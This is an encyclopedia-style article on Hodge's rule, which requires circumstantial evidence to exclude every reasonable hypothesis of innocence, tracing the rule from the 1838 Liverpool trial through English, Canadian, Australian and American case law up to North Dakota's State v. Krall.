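# The rule that circumstantial proof must exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence

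## Hodge's trial and what the rule says

Hodge's rule is a rule of evidence in the criminal law of common-law countries, named after an English murder trial of 1838. It applies when nobody can testify to seeing the crime and the prosecution must rely on inference from surrounding facts. A court may then convict only if those facts are inconsistent with every reasonable conclusion except the guilt of the accused. Courts in Canada and the United States came to apply the same requirement, but the highest courts of the United States (in 1954) and England (in 1973) later rejected it.

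### The trial at Liverpool

Baron Alderson ("Baron" was the title of a judge of the Court of Exchequer) presided over Hodge's trial at the Liverpool Summer Assizes, one of the periodic sittings at which visiting judges tried serious crimes. Berger, in *The Rule in Hodge's Case* (2005), quotes the facts from the law report. A woman was carrying money home from market when someone robbed and killed her in or near a lane. Hodge knew her well, and witnesses had seen him close to the lane very shortly before. Four other people were together in the same lane at about the same time. Some hours later, and some miles away, Hodge buried something that was found the next day to be money, in an amount that corresponded "generally" with what the woman was thought to have been carrying. According to the report itself, *Hodge's Case* (1838), none of these facts alone amounted to a presumption of guilt.

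Alderson told the jurors that the case consisted entirely of circumstances. Before they could convict, they had to be satisfied that the circumstances were consistent with Hodge's having committed the act and that the facts were "inconsistent with any other rational conclusion than that the prisoner was the guilty person". He warned them that people are prone to look for facts that establish their theory, and often to distort those facts slightly. People forget, he said, that a single circumstance inconsistent with the theory is "of more importance than all the rest", because it destroys the hypothesis of guilt. The jury acquitted Hodge.

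A man who has just killed for money would want to hide it, so guilt explains the burial well. But a man may also bury his own savings, or money stolen from somebody else, and a rough match in the amount does not show whose coins they were. Hodge would be expected near the lane if he were the murderer, but he might also have been there because he lived or worked nearby, and one of the four others was the murderer. Every item fits guilt, but Alderson's direction required the jurors to ask whether the items together could also be explained another way. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody can tell whether this jury would have acquitted Hodge without that direction.

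The warning guards against a different mistake from the one in that example. A jury can overlook an innocent explanation that also fits the facts, or it can ignore a fact that doesn't fit the theory of guilt. In *A Practical Treatise of the Law of Evidence* (third edition, 1842), the barrister Thomas Starkie describes a case in which one such fact disproved a theory of suicide rather than guilt. A citizen of Liège was found shot dead with his own pistol beside him, and nobody had seen anyone enter or leave the house. He appeared to have killed himself until someone examined the ball and found it too large for the pistol. Starkie advised great caution with such facts, since the one that doesn't fit may itself be mistaken. But if it holds up under investigation, the hypothesis must be rejected, even when nobody can suggest another.

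### Direct evidence, circumstantial evidence and the standard of proof

The rule depends on the distinction between direct and circumstantial evidence. Direct evidence, if the jury believes it, establishes the disputed fact without any further inference. Berger gives the example of a witness who saw the accused point a gun at the victim and fire. Circumstantial evidence is evidence of other facts, from which the jury has to infer the disputed one. Suppose the witness saw only the accused running from the scene with a smoking gun in his hand. Even if the jury believes the witness, it still has to decide whether the accused was the murderer or, perhaps, a bystander who found the victim, picked up the gun and ran for help.

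Whether evidence is direct or circumstantial depends on what a party uses it to prove, so the same testimony can be both. *Appellate Review of Circumstantial Evidence in Indiana Criminal Cases* (1974), a note in the *Indiana Law Review*, borrows the evidence scholar Charles McCormick's example of testimony that a man fled after a stabbing, which is direct evidence that he fled and circumstantial evidence that he did the stabbing. People dispute whether the extra step of inference makes circumstantial evidence more dangerous than direct evidence, and psychologists have since produced some evidence on the question.

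With either kind of evidence, the prosecution bears the burden of proof. It must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused need not establish innocence. A juror who has considered all the evidence and still has a doubt founded on reason, rather than a merely imaginable one, must acquit. Older lawyers explained the standard through the idea of "moral certainty", their name for the highest assurance available about events in the world, which cannot be proved with the complete certainty of mathematics. Wills, in *An Essay on the Principles of Circumstantial Evidence*, described it as the state of judgment in which a person of sound mind would act without hesitation in the most important concerns of life. According to Shapiro (1991), in *"Beyond Reasonable Doubt" and "Probable Cause"*, English judges drew such ideas from seventeenth-century religious and scientific writers because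 they had to tell jurors how sure to be and the earlier common law offered little guidance.

### The older suspicion of inference

Lawyers had distrusted inference long before Alderson. After the twelfth century, courts on the Continent followed a system developed by church lawyers and scholars of Roman law, now known as Roman-canon procedure. In most criminal cases it required "full proof", which meant two good witnesses or a confession. Shapiro compares the judge to an accountant adding up fractions of proof. Circumstances pointing to guilt, called *indicia*, could not in principle add up to a full proof, however strong. But they could justify torture, and a confession made under torture counted. Berger, relying on the legal historian Mirjan Damaška, traces this ranking of evidence to Aristotle's trust in the senses. It placed what a witness had seen near the top and what a judge inferred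 at the bottom.

Practice was looser than doctrine. Shapiro describes Italian judges who convicted on "undoubted" *indicia* and imposed a fine or corporal punishment instead of death. For secret crimes such as witchcraft, where two eyewitnesses were unlikely, the law allowed the full penalty on circumstantial evidence alone.

England had juries and never adopted the arithmetic of full and half proofs, but English lawyers borrowed some of the Continental learning, including a stock example about a bloody sword. In the version given by the seventeenth-century judge Sir Edward Coke, someone in a house is run through with a sword and dies at once, a witness sees a man come out with a bloody sword, and no other man was in the house at the time. Coke held that such a "violent presumption" often amounts to full proof. The sword would prove much less if another man had been in the house, so Coke's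 example already depended on excluding other explanations. The evidence against Hodge did not exclude them, because four other people were in the lane. Coke also reported the case of a man executed for murdering his niece, who later turned up alive, and he cautioned judges against relying too hastily on bare presumptions where a life was at stake.

By the time of Hodge's trial, writers of treatises were turning such cautions into a method. Starkie set four requirements for proof by circumstances:

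1. The prosecution must fully establish the circumstances on which the conclusion rests.
2. All the facts must be consistent with the hypothesis of guilt.
3. The circumstances must be of a "conclusive nature and tendency", and not merely make guilt more probable than something else.
4. They must exclude every other hypothesis to a moral certainty.

Wills described the last of these as a procedure. One lists the other reasonable explanations of the facts that are consistent with innocence, examines each rigorously, and may conclude that the accused is guilty only after eliminating them all. Wills held that a theory's ability to account for all the facts is no reason to infer that it is true.

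Berger sees Hodge's rule as the common law's version of the old preference for eyewitness testimony over inference. That seems right about the rule's origins, and Wills still held that preference. He called circumstantial evidence "inherently inferior to direct and positive testimony", and thought that a party invited suspicion by offering it when direct evidence was available. Berger's description fits Starkie less well. Starkie wrote that circumstances need only produce moral certainty, and that even direct testimony gives no higher ground for belief. For him, the exclusion of other hypotheses "invests mere circumstances with the force of proof". On this view, the rule states what circumstantial evidence has to achieve more than it expresses distrust, and evidence that achieves it can support a conviction as well as an eyewitness can. This agrees with Shapiro's longer history, in which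 English lawyers gradually gave up the belief that direct testimony was always superior.

### Whether the direction was new

Alderson almost certainly did not invent the test. Wills cites two earlier directions by Chief Baron Macdonald. In one, given at the trial of a man named Patch, which Wills dates to 1805, Macdonald said the jury must be satisfied that there was "no rational mode of accounting for the circumstances" except the prisoner's guilt. This is in substance Alderson's test, a generation before Hodge. Later cases also suggest that he did not originate it. At John Tawell's murder trial in 1845, Baron Parke told the jury to ask whether the proved facts were consistent with any rational supposition other than guilt, and said that he "invariably" advised juries so. In *Sumner v. State* (1841), the Supreme Court of Indiana approved an instruction that circumstantial evidence should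 exclude every supposition inconsistent with guilt. That was only three years after Alderson spoke at the Liverpool assizes, so the two courts more likely drew on a common stock of ideas.

Wills's own book is weaker evidence on this point than it looks. In the preface to the first edition, dated February 1838, some months before the trial, he said that few of his generalisations were strictly original. But he rewrote parts of the book in later editions, and the passage that sets Alderson beside Macdonald comes from the fourth, whose publication his son oversaw in 1862.

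Alderson's contribution was his wording of the rule, which Wills thought more exact than Macdonald's and which was short enough for other judges to repeat. He may also have added the warning about the mind's habit of bending facts, which has no counterpart in the earlier directions that Wills quotes.

However, judges may usually give a direction without being obliged to give it. Parke told the jury "I advise you", and nothing in Macdonald's words suggests that a conviction without them would have been unlawful. Later English judges could therefore deny that Hodge's trial had ever laid down a binding rule.

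### Three jobs under one name

Courts have since used the test in several ways, and arguments about "the rule" are often confused because the speakers have different uses in mind.

Alderson used the rule as a jury instruction, which is part of what a judge tells jurors about the law before they deliberate. (English and Australian lawyers call this a direction, and Canadians a charge.) The dispute over this use is whether the judge must say something like it, and whether it helps jurors or confuses them. The wording could be strong. One handwritten American instruction, transcribed on FromThePage, required jurors to acquit unless the circumstances excluded "every other hypothesis but the single one of guilt". A note on the sheet records that the judge gave the instruction over an objection.

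When a judge sits without a jury, the test becomes a rule for the judge's own reasoning rather than an instruction to jurors. A judge can misapply it in favour of the accused as well as against. *R. v. O'Brien* (2010), a Nova Scotia Court of Appeal decision that cites *Hodge's Case*, includes a passage criticising a trial judge who, in applying the rule, had based a reasonable doubt on evidence that did not exist.

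The rule's remaining use is in sufficiency review, where a court decides whether the evidence could lawfully support a conviction. In *Schusler v. State* (1868), one of the cases in *Appellate Review of Circumstantial Evidence in Indiana Criminal Cases*, someone struck a grocer on the head as he locked up his store, and the blow killed him. Schusler had threatened him, and Schusler's footprints were among those in the alley beside the store. The Supreme Court of Indiana overturned the conviction because the facts left open a reasonable hypothesis of innocence. Overturning a jury's verdict is a larger power than Alderson used when he told jurors how to reason and left the verdict to them.

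A court can accept the test for one of these uses and reject it for another. From 1901 to 1968, the Indiana courts generally approved the instruction for juries but held that judges on appeal should not apply the test themselves.

### *Commonwealth v. Webster*

The best-known American statement of the rule came twelve years after Hodge's trial, in the trial of John Webster for the murder of Dr George Parkman. Parkman disappeared in Boston on 23 November 1849. Searchers later found parts of a body at the medical college where Webster had his laboratory, some in a vault and some, badly burnt, in a furnace. Nobody had seen a killing, and several defence witnesses swore they had seen Parkman about the city later that afternoon. The jury convicted Webster. According to PBS's history of the case, many critics in 1850 thought the conviction unfair because all the evidence was circumstantial and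 other people had access to the laboratory.

Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw had tried to meet the general objection in his charge to the jury in *Commonwealth v. Webster* (1850). He reasoned that people who plan crimes seek secrecy, so a law that always required an eyewitness would leave many crimes unpunished. Some inferences, he said, are certain. Footprints in fresh snow prove that something has walked there, and their shape shows whether it was a man, a bird or a four-footed animal. But the jurors had to draw their inferences with care, and Shaw gave them rules that closely resemble those of Starkie, whose treatise Webster's counsel had cited. If any one fact necessary to the conclusion was wholly inconsistent with guilt, the charge must fail. The circumstances as a whole must "to a moral certainty exclude every other hypothesis". If the jurors could accept everything the evidence tended to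 show and still explain it without Webster's guilt, the proof failed, even if guilt was strongly probable.

Shaw illustrated this with the question of whose body it was. The height and shape of the remains matched Parkman's, but they would also have matched those of many other people, so they could not settle the point. A set of false teeth from the furnace could, if the jury accepted that a dentist had made those very teeth for Parkman and that the limbs and the burnt remains came from one body. The height and shape then gave lesser support, by agreeing with that conclusion and helping to answer any suggestion that the body was someone else's.

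*A Review of the Webster Case* (1850), a pamphlet by a New York lawyer, quotes the American treatise writer Simon Greenleaf on its title page. Greenleaf wrote that the evidence in a civil case need only, on the whole, agree with and support a party's hypothesis, but in a criminal case it must exclude every hypothesis except guilt.

Shaw's definition of reasonable doubt limits the phrase "every other hypothesis", which read literally would make conviction impossible, since an ingenious person can always think of one more. He told the jury that reasonable doubt is the state of a case in which jurors, having compared and considered all the evidence, cannot say that they feel "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty", that the charge is true. It is "not mere possible doubt", he said, because everything in human affairs is open to some possible or imaginary doubt. If the law insisted on absolute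 certainty, he added, it would have to exclude circumstantial evidence altogether. Alderson's reported direction does not mention reasonable doubt. Shaw defined it almost immediately after discussing the exclusion of other hypotheses, but did not say whether these were two requirements or one.

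## Whether the rule adds anything to proof beyond reasonable doubt

If excluding other hypotheses is simply part of proof beyond reasonable doubt, a judge who has explained reasonable doubt properly has no need to mention other hypotheses as well. The highest courts of the United States and England gave up the instruction on this ground, and Canada's Supreme Court came close to doing so. Their argument, which can be called the redundancy argument, has three premises:

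1. A reasonable explanation of the evidence on which the accused is innocent is already a reasonable doubt.
2. Jurors who have had a proper instruction on reasonable doubt will see this for themselves.
3. A second formula will confuse them, because it suggests that circumstantial evidence has to meet a standard of its own.

Few people on either side deny the first premise. A juror who thinks that one of the four other people in the lane may well have killed the woman near Liverpool cannot also be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Hodge did it. The other two premises, by contrast, are predictions about what jurors will do when they hear certain words, and judges have mostly treated them as common sense.

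### The Hollands' suitcase

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the argument in *Holland v. United States* (1954), although the case was an awkward one for that argument. Marion Holland and his wife ran a hotel, bar and restaurant. During 1948 their wealth grew by about $32,000, and they reported less than a third of that as taxable income. Prosecutors charged them with tax evasion and relied on the "net worth" method. Investigators add up what a taxpayer owns at the start of a period, measure how much it grows each year, add living expenses and compare the total with the income on the tax return. If the gap is large, the prosecution asks the jury to infer that the taxpayer hid income.

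The method works only if the starting figure is right. The Hollands said they had started with about $113,000 in cash, most of it saved before 1933 and kept in $100 bills. If that was true, they had been spending old savings. The government had no direct evidence against the story, so it argued that people with that much cash would not have lived as the Hollands had. They had lost a café business, left $35,000 of debts unpaid, lost their furniture over a balance of $92.20 and lived apart for some eight years because it was cheaper. The jury convicted them both.

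The Hollands complained that the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that circumstantial evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis other than guilt. Justice Clark, writing for the Court, answered that such an instruction is "confusing and incorrect" when jurors have been properly instructed on reasonable doubt. He wrote that circumstantial evidence may point to a wholly wrong result, but so may testimony. In either case, jurors use their experience of people and events to weigh the chance that the evidence correctly points to guilt against the chance that it is inaccurate or ambiguous. He concluded that the Court could require no more than that they be convinced beyond reasonable doubt.

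The claim that the instruction is redundant is hard to reconcile with calling it "confusing" and "incorrect". An instruction that merely restates reasonable doubt may waste the jury's time, but it can't be incorrect. An incorrect instruction must require something that the ordinary standard does not, so it isn't redundant. Clark probably objected to what the instruction implies. A juror told to exclude innocent explanations of *circumstantial* evidence might conclude that the law requires less when there is an eyewitness, or that it requires more than proof beyond reasonable doubt when there is none. Clark did not say this explicitly, but his comparison with testimony suggests it.

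The rest of his opinion fits the ruling less well. Clark called the net worth method "fraught with danger for the innocent". He feared that jurors would take the crime as proved once the government had established its figures, especially if they had its charts in the jury room and no instructions to put them on guard. Where the case rests only on inferences from such figures, he wrote, its strength depends on "effective negation of reasonable explanations by the taxpayer inconsistent with guilt". If investigators fail to check a taxpayer's leads when they reasonably could, the trial judge may treat the leads as true and keep the case from the jury. But the government did not have to rule out every conceivable gift, loan or inheritance once it had shown a likely taxable source, in this case unrecorded takings at the hotel. Even so, the opinion gave judges a test close to Alderson's while keeping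 that test from jurors.

Clark's ruling also assumed a proper explanation of reasonable doubt, and the Hollands' jury had a poor one. The trial judge described it as the kind of doubt that jurors might be willing to act on in the serious affairs of their own lives. Clark thought the judge should have described a doubt that would make a person *hesitate* to act, which is nearly the opposite. The Court let the conviction stand anyway, observing that attempts to explain the phrase do not usually make it any clearer. That observation counts against the second premise, because jurors who struggle with the definition may not work out what follows from it.

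### Canada and the House of Lords

Canadian judges had adopted the rule well before *Holland*. Berger traces the cases from *McLean v. The King* (1933), where the Supreme Court of Canada called it "of last importance" that jurors in a wholly or mainly circumstantial case should realise that guilt must be the only reasonable explanation of the established facts. The Court prescribed no exact words, but it advised judges to use Alderson's or their equivalent. In *Comba v. The King* (1938), it described the requirement as a long-settled rule of the common law. In *Lizotte v. The King* (1951), Justice Cartwright resolved a doubt about how much of the case had to be circumstantial. He held that the judge must give the direction whenever proof of any essential ingredient of the offence depended on circumstantial evidence, even if there was direct evidence on other points.

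A year after the American ruling, the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Boucher v. The Queen* (1955), in which the trial judge had explained reasonable doubt adequately but misdirected the jury on Hodge's rule. If the rule were redundant, the adequate explanation should have made up for the misdirection. The Court still treated the misdirection as an error, and Cartwright wrote that the rule was "quite distinct" from the requirement of a direction on reasonable doubt.

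*Lizotte* was so broad that almost every trial would need the direction, because unless the accused confesses, intent is usually inferred from what they did. The defence in *R. v. Mitchell* (1964) made this argument. Justice Spence, for the majority, thought it took the rule too far and confined the rule to the criminal act, leaving out the mental element. Hodge's jury had to decide who killed the woman, not what the killer intended, and Alderson had spoken of Hodge's "having committed the act". Cartwright dissented on this point and would have kept the rule for every element.

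Spence read Alderson accurately, but this is a weak reason for the limit. A juror can infer guilt too quickly about intention as easily as about identity. A man who fires a gun, for example, may have meant to kill someone or to frighten them. The limit is easier to understand as a way to stop the instruction becoming routine. Yet a warning that belongs in almost every trial might as well be part of the ordinary explanation of the standard of proof, and in *Mitchell* both judges were moving towards that view. Spence wrote that the direction neither added to nor subtracted from the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Cartwright, who had called the two rules distinct nine years before, now called Hodge's rule a "corollary" of the other. In *R. v. John* (1971), Justice Ritchie described Alderson's language as nothing more than "a graphic illustration" of the general principle.

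In *McGreevy v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1973), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the conviction of a man for a murder that nobody claimed to have seen. It held that a judge in such a case must give the general direction on reasonable doubt, but need not also tell the jury expressly that the facts have to be inconsistent with any reasonable conclusion other than guilt. Lord Morris of Borth-y-Gest thought it took "no more than ordinary common sense" to see that, if one suggested inference from a piece of evidence leads to guilt and another to innocence, jurors cannot be satisfied of guilt on that evidence alone unless they wholly reject the innocent inference. He added that courts should not assume jurors will stop reasoning or forget the basic direction when they weigh a great many pieces of evidence.

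Lord Morris therefore accepted what Hodge's rule requires, and denied only that jurors need to hear it. But the jurors in his example have an easy task, because somebody has already suggested both inferences and they need only notice that they can't convict unless the innocent one is excluded. Alderson worried about people who look for facts to fit a theory they already hold, and such a juror may never compare the two inferences. In most trials defence counsel will put the innocent inference forward, so Lord Morris's confidence is often reasonable. It is less reasonable when the defence is weak and nobody has pressed the jury to look for an innocent explanation.

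Chief Justice Laskin of Canada, encouraged by *McGreevy*, wrote in *R. v. Cooper* (1978) that the time had come to reject the Hodge formula "as an inexorable rule of law in Canada". He would have left the wording to the trial judge's good sense, with a reminder that the traditional charge on reasonable doubt was the safest and simplest. Laskin was dissenting, though lawyers have often quoted this passage as the end of the rule. Ritchie, writing for the majority, also rejected the formula as an inexorable rule, but he still required the judge to make plain to the jurors that they must be satisfied, beyond reasonable doubt, that guilt was the only reasonable inference from the proven facts. He said that a charge that did this was "enough".

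Berger reads the majority as freeing judges from Alderson's wording, which *McLean* had never imposed on them, while keeping their duty to convey Alderson's point when proof of the act or the offender's identity depends on circumstantial evidence. This reading fits Ritchie's words more naturally, though the Ontario Court of Appeal and an influential treatise took the view that the special duty no longer existed. In *R. v. Mezzo* (1986), Justice McIntyre of the Supreme Court remarked in passing that *Cooper* had made the rule part of the general consideration of reasonable doubt.

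The Supreme Court found another use for the connection in *R. v. Rhee* (2001). The trial judge's explanation of reasonable doubt had fallen short of the Court's guidelines, but the judge had also told the jurors that guilt must be the only reasonable inference from the facts. Justice Arbour held that this instruction helped to save the charge. If the instruction can help to repair a weak explanation of reasonable doubt, jurors learn something from it about what reasonable doubt is. The substance of the test survives in Canada. In *R. v. Villaroman* (2016), the Supreme Court asked whether the jury could reasonably find guilt to be the only reasonable conclusion on all the evidence, as O'Connell (2016) reports in *Establishing Guilt Solely on Circumstantial Evidence*.

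### Berger's defence of a separate instruction

Berger gives three replies to the redundancy argument, which concern the purpose, the practical value and the function of the instruction.

He argues that the charge on reasonable doubt tells jurors who bears the burden of proof and conveys the presumption of innocence, whereas Hodge's rule warns them about the dangers of one kind of evidence. He considers it a conceptual mistake to treat one as part of the other when their purposes are so different. Their purposes do differ, but an instruction can have its own purpose and still be unnecessary if jurors already do what it requires. He also assumes that inference is dangerous in a way that testimony is not, which Clark denied.

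In his practical reply, Berger draws on research by David Schum and Anne Martin, who found that people combining a large body of evidence in their heads may ignore contradictory items or even count them as support. Attentive people coped better when alerted to such subtleties, and Berger regards Hodge's direction as a way for judges to alert jurors. He also cites Canada's wrongful convictions, in particular the inquiry into Guy Paul Morin's murder conviction, and thinks it perverse to remove a safeguard when well-meaning juries are known to have convicted innocent people.

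Both points support telling jurors to be careful, but they give less support to this instruction. Contradictory testimony misled Schum and Martin's subjects, so they needed a warning about that rather than about circumstantial evidence. The Canadian inquiries that Berger cites blamed, among other things, inadequate disclosure, jailhouse informants and bad identification procedures. A juror who believes an informant's invented story of a confession has little left to infer, so a warning about inference would not stop the error. The instruction is more useful for forensic evidence, which was the Morin report's main concern about circumstantial proof. When an expert reports a matching fibre, a juror should ask how else it could have got there.

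The strongest reply concerns the rule's function. In *R. v. Lifchus* (1997) the Supreme Court of Canada suggested a charge that tells jurors what counts as a reasonable doubt and that they must be sure of guilt. This charge describes a state of mind but doesn't explain how to reach it when guilt has to be inferred from other facts. Berger argues that Hodge's rule gives jurors a way to reason, which they may need even if the description already implies it. This reply grants the first premise of the redundancy argument but attacks the second, because people who hear an instruction may not think of what logically follows from it.

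The High Court of Australia's *Peacock v The King* (1911) illustrates what a search for innocent explanations can uncover. Samuel Peacock, a doctor aged over seventy, ran a private hospital in Melbourne. Mary Davies, who was pregnant and unmarried, entered it in August 1911 as "Mrs Nelson", fell seriously ill and was never heard of again. Her lover testified that Peacock told him she was dead and said he had burnt her clothes. Police found pieces of her jewellery in Peacock's pocket, and buttons, hooks and a boot heel in the ashes of a fire at his farm. The prosecution argued that he had performed an illegal abortion, that she had died of it and that he had disposed of the body. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that if Peacock had disposed of the body to hide something, they could infer that he had performed the illegal operation. Jurors could easily feel sure of his guilt on that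 reasoning, and they convicted him.

Chief Justice Griffith thought that the body would, at most, have shown that the miscarriage was no accident. It would not have shown who had caused it, or whether that had happened before the woman reached the hospital. Peacock said that she had come to him already bleeding and in danger of a miscarriage, and a consent form in her handwriting, found in his desk, gave this some support. On the evidence, nobody had thought of concealing a body until Peacock learned that she was not married. An innocent doctor might then have feared that no one would believe him. Griffith concluded that there was a reasonable hypothesis of innocence.

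His two colleagues disagreed and held that the jury could properly have found that Peacock caused her death. They ordered a new trial on the separate ground that the trial judge had told the jury to disregard Peacock's unsworn statement wherever it conflicted with sworn evidence. Hodge's test therefore did not lead three experienced judges to the same answer, but it did lead Griffith to examine an explanation that a juror could easily have missed. A person can decide whether they are sure by consulting their own conviction, but they have to go back to the evidence to work out what else could explain it.

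Even so, the functional reply is open to objection. Alderson's direction gives jurors little guidance on how to reason. It largely restates the standard they must reach, and they have to work out for themselves that they should think of other conclusions and test each one. Wills's procedure of listing the alternatives and eliminating them is much closer to what a juror would need.

The more serious difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to direct evidence. An eyewitness may be lying or mistaken, so a juror should ask what else could explain the testimony. Berger gives a good reason to tell jurors to look for innocent explanations, but no reason to tell them so only when the evidence is circumstantial, and to that extent Clark's objection still holds.

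### England after *McGreevy*

English judges have given up the formula but still see a need for some of what it did. In *Kelly v R* (2015) the Court of Appeal confirmed that the law does not require a judge to explain the difference between direct and circumstantial proof, or to use any particular words. But it said that such a direction guards against two risks, that jurors may speculate instead of drawing a sure inference and that they may neglect evidence that weakens or even excludes the inference of guilt. Alderson gave his warning about the single inconsistent fact to guard against the second risk.

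Kelly's trial judge had listed the ten main features of the prosecution evidence, orally and in writing. In summing up, the judge went through the evidence on each, the defence's case about it and the question the jury had to settle. The appeal judges approved, though they pointed out that the case was not mainly circumstantial, because two witnesses said Kelly had confessed to them. A summary like that arguably guides jurors better than Alderson's sentence, since it sets out the actual alternatives.

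English jurors need not hear Alderson's test. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), a handbook for judges, contains a model direction for cases in which all the prosecution evidence is circumstantial. Under it, jurors decide which pieces of evidence are reliable and what conclusions they can fairly draw from them together. They must not guess, and they must finally decide whether the prosecution has made them sure. The judge also summarises the defence's arguments, but the direction does not include an instruction to look for an innocent explanation. The handbook does suggest that judges use Alderson's test when deciding whether a circumstantial case should go to the jury at all, by asking whether a reasonable jury could "exclude all realistic possibilities consistent with the defendant's innocence".

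In *Regina v Garry Cooper* (2022), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a case in which the jury had asked for any more direction on circumstantial evidence. Cooper led a drug-dealing group. Some of his men attacked a flat that a rival group had taken over, and its tenant, Ross Ball, died of his wounds. No witness saw Cooper order the attack. The prosecution relied on his position in the group, a pattern of telephone contact with his men before and after the attack, and a text in which one of them wrote that "Boss man" was going to pay. The jurors sent their request in a note while considering their verdict. The judge referred them back to his written directions, which followed the *Compendium*, and read the definition out again.

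Cooper's new lawyer argued on appeal that jurors who had understood the directions would not have asked. She said the judge should have told them to consider whether they could exclude all other possibilities consistent with innocence. The court refused permission to appeal. It said that no particular form of words was necessary as long as the direction as a whole was fair and balanced, and that the jurors had evidently got what they needed because they returned their verdicts soon afterwards.

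That last inference is uncertain, since a jury may also stop asking because it sees that no further help will come. The note is weak evidence against the premise that properly directed jurors will see the point unaided, because it doesn't reveal what puzzled them. A survey described in the New Law Journal highlighted a serious risk that jurors take "sure", the word English judges use for the criminal standard, to mean "absolutely certain", and suggested that they need more help with the types of doubt that require acquittal. Jurors who make this mistake ask too much of the prosecution. Telling them that only *reasonable* alternatives count might make them more willing to convict, which is the opposite of what the instruction's defenders and critics usually expect.

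English judges also sometimes have to direct the jury on circumstantial evidence. In *R v Pemberton*, reported by Counsel, a magazine for barristers, police had found the defendant on his property, which was being used to grow cannabis. He said that he had let it and that other people were responsible for the drugs. The Court of Appeal held the conviction unsafe because the judge should have directed the jury on circumstantial evidence and drawing inferences.

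### Australia keeps the instruction

In *Peacock*, Griffith said that judges tell jurors to acquit if there is any reasonable hypothesis consistent with innocence, "whether they are bound to give such a direction or not". Australian judges still do this, despite *Holland* and *McGreevy*. Under the direction suggested in Queensland Courts' *Circumstantial Evidence*, a chapter of the state's handbook for judges last reviewed in March 2025, guilt must be the only rational inference from the circumstances, and jurors must acquit if there is any reasonable possibility consistent with innocence. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales's *Inferences*, reviewed in September 2025, suggests telling jurors not to draw an inference that the prosecution needs for an element of the offence unless it is the only one reasonably available. That wording covers intention as well as the act, so it has no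 exception like the one in *Mitchell*.

The Queensland Courts fully accept the first premise of the redundancy argument. Their commentary describes the direction as a way of conveying or emphasising the meaning of "beyond reasonable doubt", and in the direction itself the judge tells jurors that the duty to acquit "follows from" that standard. Clark and Lord Morris took the same premise as a reason to leave the instruction out. But if excluding innocent explanations is part of what the standard means, a judge who says so is explaining the standard, which is redundant only for jurors who already understand it.

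### The American states and *State v. Krall*

*Holland* governed federal trials and left the states free to keep the instruction, but most did not. In *Everett Moore v. State of Mississippi* (2018), a justice of the Mississippi Supreme Court, writing separately, observed that every federal court and the vast majority of state courts saw no error in refusing it. Mississippi was then still an exception, and the court overturned Moore's murder conviction because the trial judge had refused the instruction.

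Three years later, the Mississippi Supreme Court reversed itself in *Nevels v. State* (2021). Police had found keys that opened a car in an adjacent parking lot, and drugs inside the car. A jury convicted Johnny Nevels of possessing the drugs after the trial judge refused him a circumstantial evidence instruction. Five justices overruled the cases that had required the instruction, and four dissented. According to the State of Mississippi's *Evidence Instructions Changed* (2021), Justice Kitchens wrote for the dissenters that the instruction was meant to reduce the odds of convicting innocent people of "unseen, unconfessed crimes". The same announcement described the old instructions as "ramping up the burden of proof". If jurors also understood them that way, the instructions were not redundant, and Clark had reason to call them incorrect.

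The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had abolished the jury instruction earlier, in the early 1980s, and in *Geesa v. State* (1991) it stopped using the same test to review convictions. In *Geesa* it also ordered trial judges to give jurors a full definition of reasonable doubt, in keeping with the condition Clark had attached to his ruling, but it dropped that requirement in 2000. California courts still give the instruction. As CriminalDefenseLawyer's *The Circumstantial Evidence Jury Instruction* explains, jurors there have to find both that the circumstantial evidence is consistent with guilt and that it is not reasonably consistent with innocence. Whether judges should apply such a test when reviewing a verdict, as courts in Florida, Minnesota and Louisiana have done, is a separate question.

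North Dakota is the most recent state to change its law, which its Supreme Court did in *State v. Krall* in January 2026. Alice Queirolo owned a house in Minot and rented a basement room to Shawnee Krall. She had a brain tumour and a shunt to drain fluid, so she messaged her mother every morning to show that she was well. On 21 December 2020 she sent an emoji at 6.18 a.m. and did not come to work. A police officer found her phone in the kitchen next to a burning candle. Officers later searched Krall's car without a warrant and found her body, but the courts suppressed everything that came from the search. The jurors therefore never learned that her body had been found, and had to infer that she was dead, that somebody had killed her and that it was Krall.

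Much of the evidence was circumstantial. A surveillance camera had recorded Krall that morning pushing a parked car out of the way with his Ford, backing the Ford into the garage, closing the door and driving out again less than an hour later. He left the Ford, locked, on another man's property. The day before, he had sent Queirolo five video messages, and the prosecution argued that the last showed a motive, because he felt she had disrespected him. He tried to turn police attention to the other lodger, who was out of the state. A fellow prisoner also testified that Krall said he had raped a girl and killed her because she was going to tell. The English judges in *Kelly* counted such testimony as direct evidence.

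The defence argued that many things could have caused Queirolo's death, and it offered the trial judge two versions of Hodge's rule. The first allowed jurors to convict on circumstantial evidence alone if it met two numbered conditions: it convinced them beyond reasonable doubt, and it was "conclusive and excludes every reasonable hypothesis of innocence". The second required the circumstantial evidence to be "consistent", with no piece contradicting another, and to exclude every reasonable theory except guilt.

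The judge refused both and gave an instruction based on the state's standard text. It illustrated circumstantial evidence with the example of ground that is bare when you go to sleep and covered with snow when you wake. The judge told jurors that the law makes no distinction between direct and circumstantial evidence, and that they could convict on circumstantial evidence alone if it was strong enough for them to find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The jury convicted Krall of murder, and the judge sentenced him to life without parole.

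Krall had a respectable argument on appeal. In *State v. Dymowski* (1990), the North Dakota Supreme Court had said that circumstantial evidence at trial must be conclusive and must exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence, and no later decision had overruled it. The court had left the question open in *State v. Houle* (2022), because Houle had requested the standard instruction himself and so could not challenge it on appeal. It decided the question in *Krall*, with all five justices agreeing. The court acknowledged decisions going back to 1929 that had approved instructions much like the ones Krall wanted. It then adopted Clark's sentence from *Holland*, including the words "confusing and incorrect", and expressly overruled its earlier decisions to the extent that they held otherwise.

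The court had good grounds to uphold the conviction, given the evidence and a clear instruction on reasonable doubt. Its reasons for condemning Hodge's rule are much weaker. It repeated Clark's description of the rule as confusing and incorrect without explaining what would have confused the jurors or which part of the instruction misstated the law. It also went further than the House of Lords. An English judge may still use Alderson's language where it would help, but a North Dakota judge who did so would be giving an instruction that the state's highest court has called incorrect.

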